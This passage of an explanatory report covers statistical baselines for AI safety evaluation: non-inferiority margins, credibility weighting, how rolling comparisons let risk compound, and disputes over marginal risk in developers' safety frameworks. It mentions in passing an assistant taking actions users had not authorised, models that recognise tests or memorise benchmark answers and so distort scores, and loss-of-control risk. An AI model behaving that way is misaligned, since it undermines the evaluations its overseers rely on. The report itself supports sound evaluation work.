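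NIST also distinguishes a system's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population. The office company cares about the tasks its customers will give the assistant in future, so its baseline needs the wider uncertainty interval for the population estimate.

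Results from a small number of repeats can also look more conclusive than they are. Xiao and colleagues ran each anchor model ten times per question. When a model never succeeded, they set its chance of success to 1% to keep the calculation stable. But ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

### How paired tests save data

Comparing two systems usually takes fewer tasks when both run on the same set than when each has its own, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

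Suppose two versions each cause an incident on 1% of tasks, and the company wants to show that one is at most 3 incidents per 1,000 worse than the other. For an 80% chance of showing this when the two are equal, it needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times V}{\delta^2}$$

tasks, where *δ* is the largest acceptable difference (0.003) and *V* is the variance of the difference on one task. With separate tasks, *V* is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, so the company needs about 17,300 tasks for each version. If half of each version's incidents occur on tasks where the other also has one, the results differ on 1% of tasks. *V* is then 0.01, and the company needs about 8,700 tasks, each run with both versions.

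The saving disappears if the tasks one version fails are unrelated to the tasks the other fails. The company also has to keep each pair of results together in the analysis, or it will calculate an interval that is too wide.

### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

The 3 incidents per 1,000 in this example are a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse". The margin must be fixed in advance. The evaluator then calculates a 95% interval for the difference between the two systems. If the whole interval is below the margin, the evaluator has shown that the new system is no worse in this sense.

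Suppose the company wants to replace the filter that checks what the assistant sends out with a faster one. It could get any of these results from separate sets of tasks:

| Tasks per filter | Incidents, current filter | Incidents, faster filter | Difference per 1,000 (95% interval) | Statistically significant? | Shown to be no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 8 | +6.0 (−8.0 to +20.0) | No | No |
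| 20,000 | 200 | 206 | +0.3 (−1.7 to +2.3) | No | Yes |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,160 | +0.8 (+0.2 to +1.4) | Yes | Yes |

Small tests make it easy to report no significant difference. With 500 tasks, the company could truthfully report this even though the faster filter might cause 20 more incidents per 1,000 tasks. With 200,000 tasks, the faster filter is definitely worse, but by less than the company had decided it could accept.

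The margin should depend on the harm involved, not on how many tasks the company has the resources to run. ICH E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), the international guideline drug regulators use on what to compare a new drug with, limits the margin to the benefit the existing drug would reliably have over a placebo. With a larger margin, a useless drug could pass.

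The same applies to the filter. Suppose the assistant causes 18 incidents per 1,000 tasks without a filter and 10 with the current one, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 5 to 11. With a margin of 8, a new filter that did nothing could count as no worse than the current one. The margin has to be below 5, and a margin of 3 preserves at least some of the current filter's benefit.

ICH E10 also warns that a trial may find no difference between two drugs because it was unable to detect one. An AI test has this problem if it is too easy, if the model recognises it as a test, or if the grader misses too many incidents. Suppose the current filter allows 10 incidents per 1,000 and the faster one allows 15. A grader that misses half of them will count 5 and 7.5, so the measured difference will be 2.5 instead of 5 and could fall within the margin of 3.

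The company can guard against this by including a version that it knows to be worse. Here, it can run the same tasks with the filter off. If the test doesn't show a clear rise in incidents, equal results for the two filters mean little. (Using the same margin at every release raises a separate problem, because small losses can add up.)

### Provisional baselines

A company often has to make decisions before it has enough data. It can use a provisional baseline, as long as it limits what people may conclude from it. Suppose the assistant has had 12 incidents in 2,000 long tasks, a rate of 6 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 10.5.

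A provisional baseline like this is enough evidence to raise an alarm, but not to clear a new version. If the next version causes 20 incidents per 1,000 over a similar number of tasks, the company should stop and investigate, but a rate of 7 wouldn't justify clearing it. For any reassuring claim, the company should use the end of the interval that makes the claim harder to support: 10.5 for a claim that the current risk is acceptable, and 3.1 for a claim that a later version is no worse.

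The company should also set an end date for the provisional baseline and decide in advance how much data it needs to set a final one, such as 10,000 tasks. If it keeps checking the rate and stops when the rate looks good, it will tend to choose a baseline that is too low. Extending the date without collecting more data suggests that the provisional baseline has become permanent.

#### Borrowing from earlier experience

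Insurers face a similar problem when they set a price for a new customer or region with few claims. They use a weighted average of the new claims and earlier experience:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{new experience} + (1-Z) \times \text{prior}, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

*Z* is called the credibility of the new data, *n* is the amount of new exposure, and *k* is the amount of new exposure at which new and old data count equally. To find *k*, insurers divide the random variation within a group by the true variation between groups. If past groups differed greatly, *k* is small and the new data soon outweigh the old.

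Suppose the assistant's past releases averaged 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, and their true rates typically differed from that average by 2. Then *k* is about 2,500 tasks. With 2,000 new tasks, *Z* is 0.44, and a new rate of 6 gives an estimate of 8.2. If the true rates had typically differed by 5, *k* would be about 400, *Z* would be 0.83, and the estimate would be 6.7.

The formula assumes that the new release belongs to the same family as the old ones, which may not be true after a major change. A long series of small updates produces a large *k*, so the formula gives the old data heavy weight even though the major change has made them less relevant.

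Jang studied this problem in his June 2026 paper on insurance for driverless cars. He used data on 648 crashes involving Waymo's cars in four US cities over an estimated 116 million miles. That is an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles, counting crashes of any kind, whoever was at fault.

| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Credibility *Z* | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
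| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a *k* of about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix's own record gets less than half the weight in its estimate. Austin had the highest crash rate, but its estimate is almost the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles. Austin had 74 crashes, compared with about 41 expected at the average rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Jang estimated each city's miles from its share of Waymo's total to date, which may understate recent driving in Austin. Still, weighting can hide a warning sign in data from a new place, so evaluators should compare the new rate with the prior before combining them.

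The basic formula also treats all cities as equally relevant to a new one. Jang measured how similar cities are in their roads, population, land use and past crashes, then gave more weight to data from similar cities when estimating a new city's crash rate. Boston's estimate draws mainly on data from San Francisco, and Denver's on data from Austin and Phoenix. He also included a separate effect on the crash rate for each software version.

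His forecasts for new cities look too low. They are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, although the lowest rate in the four observed cities was 2.90. This is probably because the published formula for a new city has no term for the software version. The version behind about 99% of the records is estimated to multiply the crash rate by about 6. Including that effect would raise the forecasts to roughly 4 to 7, in line with the observed cities.

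The evidence for using similarity is also limited. When Jang predicted each city from the other three, methods that let rates differ between cities did far better than assuming one rate for all. But weighting by similarity did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. His simulations suggest that reliably detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity would take about twelve cities. An AI company with three or four past releases has even less basis for calculating precise weights.

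### When old data should count for little or nothing

Medical researchers have long debated when patients from an earlier trial can serve as controls in a new one. The statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions in *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials* (1976). Most of them carry over to AI models:

| Pocock's condition for earlier patients | Does it carry over? |
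|---|---|
| They received the same precisely defined standard treatment | Yes. The model, harness, tools and safeguards must be the same as the comparator's in the new test |
| They were in a recent study with the same rules for who could take part | Mostly. The rules for selecting tasks must match, but age matters less for a stored model than for people or real use |
| The researchers judged outcomes in the same way | Yes, and regrading old transcripts can sometimes fix a mismatch |
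| Their important characteristics were similar | Yes, for the mix of tasks. Evaluators can even use identical tasks, which doctors can't do with patients |
| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | Partly. Shared code and logs can replace shared staff, except where skill at elicitation matters |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | Yes. Reasons could include leaked test questions, a model that recognises tests, or users who have changed their habits |

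ICH E10 limits comparisons of a new treatment with past patients alone mainly to cases where the effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is predictable. An AI evaluator who relies on a stored score is in a similar position and should draw conclusions only from large gaps. Unlike a doctor, the evaluator can often run the old model again alongside the new one, which removes many of the reasons for doubt.

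Old data should get no weight if the system can now fail in ways it couldn't before, if the old record has no tasks of the relevant kind, or if nobody can rescore it under the current definition of an incident. Old data should also get no weight if they clearly conflict with the new results for no known reason. In less clear cases, the evaluator can count each old task as, say, a tenth of a new one, and report the result with and without the old data. If the two results lead to different decisions, the decision depends on an assumption about the old data, and the company needs more new tests.

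The old assistant had no access to email or shared files, so the company excludes its record from the new baseline. It still runs the old model on the new tasks for comparison.

### A baseline record

The company's completed record might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Current version of the assistant, with email, shared files and the current filter, and nobody approving steps. Exact versions are in the archive |
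| Incident | A task with at least one action the user had not authorised |
| Scope | Comparing later versions and filters on unsupervised tasks of up to 8 hours |
| Not valid for | Short supervised tasks, week-long tasks, or showing that the risk is acceptable |
| Elicitation | 20 prompts each for the old and current models, tried on 300 separate tasks |
| Runs | One run of each of 12,000 different tasks, plus 10 runs of each of 200 others. The correlation between runs of a task was about 0.5, so 10 runs are worth about 2 separate tasks |
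| Overall result | 120 incidents, or 10.0 per 1,000 tasks (95% interval 8.3 to 12.0) |
| Ordinary files | 63 incidents in 9,000 tasks, or 7.0 per 1,000 (5.4 to 9.0) |
| Confidential files | 57 incidents in 3,000 tasks, or 19.0 per 1,000 (14.4 to 24.6) |
| Confidential file sent outside the company | None in the 3,000 tasks, so the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. The target is 1 in 10,000, which needs at least 27,000 more clean tasks |
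| Old model on the same tasks | 168 incidents, or 14.0 per 1,000. The current version had 4.0 fewer (1.9 to 6.1 fewer) |
| Can the test detect harm? | Yes. With the filter off, the same tasks produced 216 incidents, or 18.0 per 1,000 |
| Scoring error | Staff checked every flag. The grader caught 57 of 60 planted incidents, and correcting for misses would raise the overall rate to about 10.5 |
| Independent check | An outside tester reran 1,000 tasks and found 12 incidents, compared with 10 in the original runs |
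| Weight given to old records | None |
| Margin for a new filter | At most 3 more incidents per 1,000, tested on at least 8,700 tasks run with both filters |
| Status | Accepted for the incident rates, provisional for confidential files sent outside |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the model, harness, tools or permissions change, if a new grader or definition can't be applied to the stored transcripts, if more than 10% of tasks take over 8 hours, or if a confidential file reaches an outsider |

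## How comparing each model only with the last one lets risk accumulate

The office company's new baseline expires whenever the model changes, and the obvious replacement is the latest version the company has accepted. Evaluators call this a rolling baseline because it changes with each release, whereas a fixed baseline stays tied to a named date, system or state of the world. A rolling baseline is useful because it compares each new release with the version customers would otherwise keep using. But the company can approve every release this way and still end up with a much riskier assistant.

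Suppose the company accepts a release if its incident rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. (The company's numbers are again invented.) After *n* releases, the highest rate this rule permits is

$$r_n = r_0 \times (1 + m)^n$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the first version's rate and *m* is the permitted increase. Starting from 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, the rule permits 11 after one release, 12.1 after two and 21.4 after eight. The final rate is 2.14 times the first rather than 1.8 times, because each 10% applies to a higher rate than the one before. After sixteen releases the limit is 4.6 times the original.

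If the margin is a fixed number of incidents instead of a percentage, the limit rises by the same amount with each release. Starting from 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, a margin of 3 more per release would allow 34 per 1,000 after eight releases. Many releases will be better than the last, but the rule would not stop the rate from reaching that limit.

The number of people harmed can grow faster than the rate. If customers also give the assistant five times as many tasks by the eighth release, it could cause almost 11 times as many incidents.

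### Noisy tests and convenient comparators

Weak tests make the problem worse. Suppose every release really is 10% worse than the last, and the company tests each one against the previous version, using 2,000 new tasks per version. If it approves a release whenever the increase isn't statistically significant, it has only about a 5% chance of detecting the first increase and about a 63% chance of approving all eight releases. Comparing the eighth release with the original, using the same number of tasks per version, would show a significant increase about 83% of the time.

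A proper non-inferiority test is much stricter, and a release exactly at the margin would pass only about 2.5% of the time. But making the test bigger doesn't stop risk from accumulating. With enough tasks, a release that is 9% worse than the last one will pass reliably, and eight such releases in a row would double the rate.

The choice of comparator can add to the permitted increase. If the company measures three older versions on 2,000 tasks each, and all three have a true rate of 10 per 1,000, the highest measured rate will average about 11.9 by chance. With that version as the comparator, a 10% margin permits a rate of about 13.1 instead of 11.

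One bad release can also raise the baseline for later ones. Suppose an urgent update raises the rate from 10 to 20, and the company keeps the update because customers need the new features. The next version then passes at 22 because the company compares it with 20 rather than the original 10.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Risk can also accumulate across a whole industry when companies measure marginal risk against each other's models. Companies still have good reason to measure marginal risk. If anyone can find a set of instructions with a search engine, stopping a model from repeating them prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than being a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

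Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability reliably, but that comparisons can be informative even when that probability is uncertain. They think using marginal risk is sensible in general and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline.

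In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They add that companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The office company's 10% rule is also relative, so the increase it permits grows as the assistant gets worse, from 1 extra incident per 1,000 tasks at the first release to almost 2 at the eighth.

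It is harder to decide which existing tools belong in the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. They also consider including models that competitors are expected to release. With that baseline, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe the two main options for a baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available that enable the most risk. They found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which one they used. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe enough compared with the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

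In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". The formula above gives exponential growth if each new model may add a fixed percentage to the risk. They think companies can use comparisons with other models but shouldn't rely on them alone, and they are strictest about open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model if the comparison turns out to be wrong, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

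Some critics would drop the concept of marginal risk altogether. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI companies to laboratories doing dangerous virus research. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic isn't acceptable just because other laboratories are careless too. With ten such laboratories, the monthly chance of a pandemic would be almost 10%.

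One developer's marginal risk can be a smaller share of the total when the total is higher. The comments on *Marginal risk is BS* discuss whether each of the roughly three to ten leading developers has a marginal risk of a third to a tenth of the total. A reply disputes this with an example of three developers at 80% each. If 80% is each developer's independent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, and stopping one developer lowers it only to 96%. At 1% each, the total is about 3%, and stopping one removes about a third of it.

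Much of this disagreement depends on who is making the decision. A single company can't control its rivals, so it can reasonably measure just the effect of its own release. A government can change the rules for every company at once, so it can compare the current situation with one in which they all keep strong safeguards. Each company's marginal risk is a poor measure of how much safer that would be.

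### What developers' policies allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table gives the wording as of October 2025. The clauses may have changed since then, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August.

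| Company | Role of other models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer |
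| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search |

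Some of these clauses have widened. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision, but both companies added one in 2025. Google DeepMind later removed part of its wording.

Read literally, Meta's threshold covers a model only if an attack could not happen without it. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker who lacked one could use the other. Neither model would then reach the threshold, and the risk could be assigned to neither company. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the threshold in practice.

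OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but to apply them the company would have to know which models attackers use elsewhere, and it can't see that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempted attacks and a rival's stop 80%. If 1,000 attackers each try once, 600 with OpenAI's model because it is better known and 400 with the rival's, 86 succeed. If OpenAI then weakens its safeguards until they stop only 81%, it is still more protective than the rival, but 194 attackers succeed. If all 1,000 had already been using the rival's model, the change would have made no difference. The clause would forbid the change in the first case and allow it in the second.

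Williams and colleagues list three conditions necessary for the total risk of misuse to stay the same. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two and think the third is unlikely. For accidents, such as bad health advice, the total rises with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds harm even if it is no more careless than the first. For loss of control, if two models each have a 1% chance of causing disaster, the combined chance is almost 2%.

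Even perfect assessments wouldn't prevent standards from slipping. One company that abandons a safeguard can trigger a sudden "race to the bottom", because the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone. Standards can also slip gradually without any company abandoning a safeguard. In this "boiling frog" dynamic, as Williams and colleagues call it, each company makes small reductions that are defensible individually, but nobody tracks their combined effect.

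This kind of argument would sound strange in most industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find occasional parallels in virus research, where another laboratory working with a familiar virus adds less risk than one working with a new virus, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

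### Creeping standards in medicine

Medical researchers call a similar problem with drugs "biocreep." A new drug passes a non-inferiority trial despite being slightly worse than the standard treatment, then becomes the comparator for the next drug. After enough rounds, the newest drug could be no better than a placebo.

The office company's assistant causes 18 incidents per 1,000 tasks without an outgoing filter and 10 with the current one. Each replacement filter is allowed up to 3 more incidents than the one before it, so the first could allow 13, the second 16 and the third 19, which is worse than having no filter.

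Whether this happens depends on which replacements the company tries. Suppose half of the candidate filters are better than the current one by 2 incidents per 1,000 and half are worse by 2. With the 8,700 paired tasks planned earlier, a better filter passes more than 99% of the time and a worse one about 15% of the time. About 87% of the accepted filters will then be improvements, so the incident rate tends to fall. If instead every candidate is worse by 2, because the engineers are trying to make the filter faster and cheaper to run, about one in seven still passes, and after four such replacements the filter has no effect.

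Creep is therefore most likely when developers are working towards something other than safety and each gain makes the system slightly less safe. This is plausibly the case for an assistant whose developer keeps removing approval steps to save customers time.

Drug regulators have a partial defence, because ICH E10 ties the margin to the existing drug's benefit over a placebo. If the company applied this rule at each replacement, it would have to stop after the second. A filter that allows 16 incidents prevents only 2 of the original 18, so a margin of 3 would be too large.

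The analogy fails in several ways. Giving seriously ill patients a placebo is often unethical, but the company can switch its filter off in a test environment, or rerun the original one, at any time. However, a drug doesn't gain new capabilities between trials, while a new model with access to email can cause harms that earlier tests didn't count. Its measured incident rate might therefore hold steady while the total risk rises.

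US medical device clearance is a closer comparison. A manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, so an AI system that reads medical scans can have a chain of predicates leading back to software that used no machine learning. Each step can look modest even if the first and last devices have little in common. The compounding formula doesn't describe these chains, because the regulator doesn't allow a fixed percentage of worsening at each step, but how the device works and what it is for can drift. The EU's code for advanced AI prevents such chains by requiring a full assessment of every newer reference model.

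### Old tests that keep producing scores

A company can also keep making rolling comparisons after the test has stopped working. If each new model takes the same test as the last, the company always has a difference to report and little reason to check the test itself.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, is an example. It contains 500 real software problems, with hidden tests that check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

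The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose as the hardest for models, but it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the flawed tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model could score higher only by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required.

The flawed problems matter more as models improve. A model that scores 60% fails 200 problems, so the 82 flawed ones could account for up to 41% of its failures. A model that scores 80% fails 100, and the flawed ones could account for up to 82%. The gap between two recent models might then come mostly from luck and memorization, even though the benchmark was informative when models were weaker.

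Moving to a newer test doesn't guarantee a fix. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test in the same style, and found problems with about 30% of its 731 tasks.

A worn-out safety test is more dangerous, because it can hide a decline. Suppose the office company has 200 test tasks with traps, such as two clients with the same name. Each release falls for slightly fewer traps than the last, so it passes every comparison. But if the tasks have leaked into the training data, the assistant may have learned those traps and be no more careful elsewhere. The company can check by writing new traps for each release. If the assistant falls for 9% of the old traps and 15% of equally difficult new ones, the old test is no longer reliable.

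### Remedies

The simplest remedy would be a margin of zero, which allows no worsening, so the permitted rate never rises. European transport rules use a similar principle, called GAMAB after its French initials, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But no finite test can prove that two systems are exactly equally safe, and about half of equally safe releases would look slightly worse by chance. A company that relies on testing therefore needs some margin and a way to stop the margins from adding up.

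#### Two baselines and a cap

The company can compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version. In the invented history below, a release must be no more than 10% worse than the previous version and no more than 25% worse than the first.

| Version | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Change from previous version | Change from first version | Passes rolling limit? | Passes fixed limit? |
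|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 10.9 | +9% | +9% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 11.8 | +8% | +18% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 12.7 | +8% | +27% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 7.0 | −45% | −30% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 9.5 | +36% | −5% | No | Yes |

Version 4, which follows two small increases, fails only the comparison with the fixed baseline. The rolling baseline is needed to detect the problem with version 6, which loses much of a large improvement. A company that used only the fixed baseline could let the rate rise from 7.0 back to 12.5 without failing a comparison.

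The 25% limit is a cap on cumulative change. A company that used the full 10% at each of the first two releases would have only about 3% left for the third, and nothing after that until the rate came down. The rail rules on additionality are similar in that a company has to count earlier small changes along with the latest one. The cap should be based on a judgement about harm. If 12.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks would be unacceptable, a cap of 25% is too high.

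A cap also has to be specific enough for others to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They note that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. A company can reinterpret a term such as "acceptable" without changing the text.

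Capping the incident rate doesn't limit the total harm if use keeps growing. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period and limits how much each component of a system may contribute. In the office company's case, a budget of 200 incidents a quarter would cover 20,000 tasks at the original rate. If use doubled, the company would have to halve the rate or restrict the number of tasks.

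A regulator could set a risk budget for the whole industry in the same way. Koessler and colleagues describe a precedent from US rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. For AI, a regulator would have to decide on a total and then divide it among companies. Ziosi and colleagues treat the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem, partly because companies use different baselines, so their results can't be added together.

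#### Full reassessment

Caps cover only the harms that the company measures. The company also needs to assess periodically whether the risk is acceptable in itself, without comparing models, and include any new ways the assistant could cause harm. US aviation uses absolute limits like this. The chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how safe the previous aircraft was.

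Estimates for AI are much less reliable than that. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions rather than settle them automatically. They also warn that a strict limit gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates, which is a good reason to involve outside assessors.

A full reassessment takes too many resources to repeat for every small update. The company could do one each year, or sooner if it has used half of its permitted cumulative increase. It also needs a plan for a bad result. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For the office company, that could mean keeping an earlier version ready to restore. For an open-weight model, the reassessment has to come before release.

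#### Retirement dates

Tests and baselines should have retirement dates, so that someone has to justify keeping them. The company might retire a test after a year, or earlier if the answers leak, an audit finds too many flawed tasks, or the best systems approach the maximum score.

Each time a company retires a baseline, it can erase the record of past increases in risk. Suppose the original version caused 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, the cap is 25% above that, at 12.5, and the current version causes 12. The company then introduces a stricter test, on which the current version causes 18. If the company starts again with a fresh 25% allowance, the new cap will be 22.5. If it counts the increase it has already used, and the two tests differ by a constant ratio, the cap will be 18.75. When the company can't link the two tests, it should do a full reassessment before setting the new baseline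 rather than assume a fresh allowance.

#### How a fixed baseline ages

Some fixed baselines are tied to a specific year. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, defines its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk relative to the tools available in 2021. Although a rival's release can't change whether a model crosses that threshold, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' models.

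Other baselines change over time even though they seem fixed. Amazon's policy mentions internet search, and an early Anthropic definition quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* refers to "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)". Internet search now includes AI summaries, so comparing a model with it is partly a comparison with AI. Microsoft refers to *currently* available tools, so its baseline is designed to change as new tools become available.

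A baseline tied to a particular year, such as 2021, doesn't change with each new model, but it is harder to measure. Few people still work with only the tools of 2021, and the defences that attackers face have also changed. Suppose an attack succeeded 10% of the time with 2021 tools against 2021 defences, and succeeds 15% of the time with today's AI against today's defences. The increase is 5 points. If the old tools would succeed only 4% of the time against today's defences, AI is adding 11 points. Both figures use 2021 as the baseline, but the 5 points measure how much the danger has grown since then, while the 11 points measure how much of today's danger comes from AI. An evaluator has to say whether the year applies to the attackers' tools alone or also to the defences.

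For some risks, no earlier year can serve as a baseline. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI. The whole risk is new, so a company that reports only the change since its last model leaves out the risk that earlier models added.
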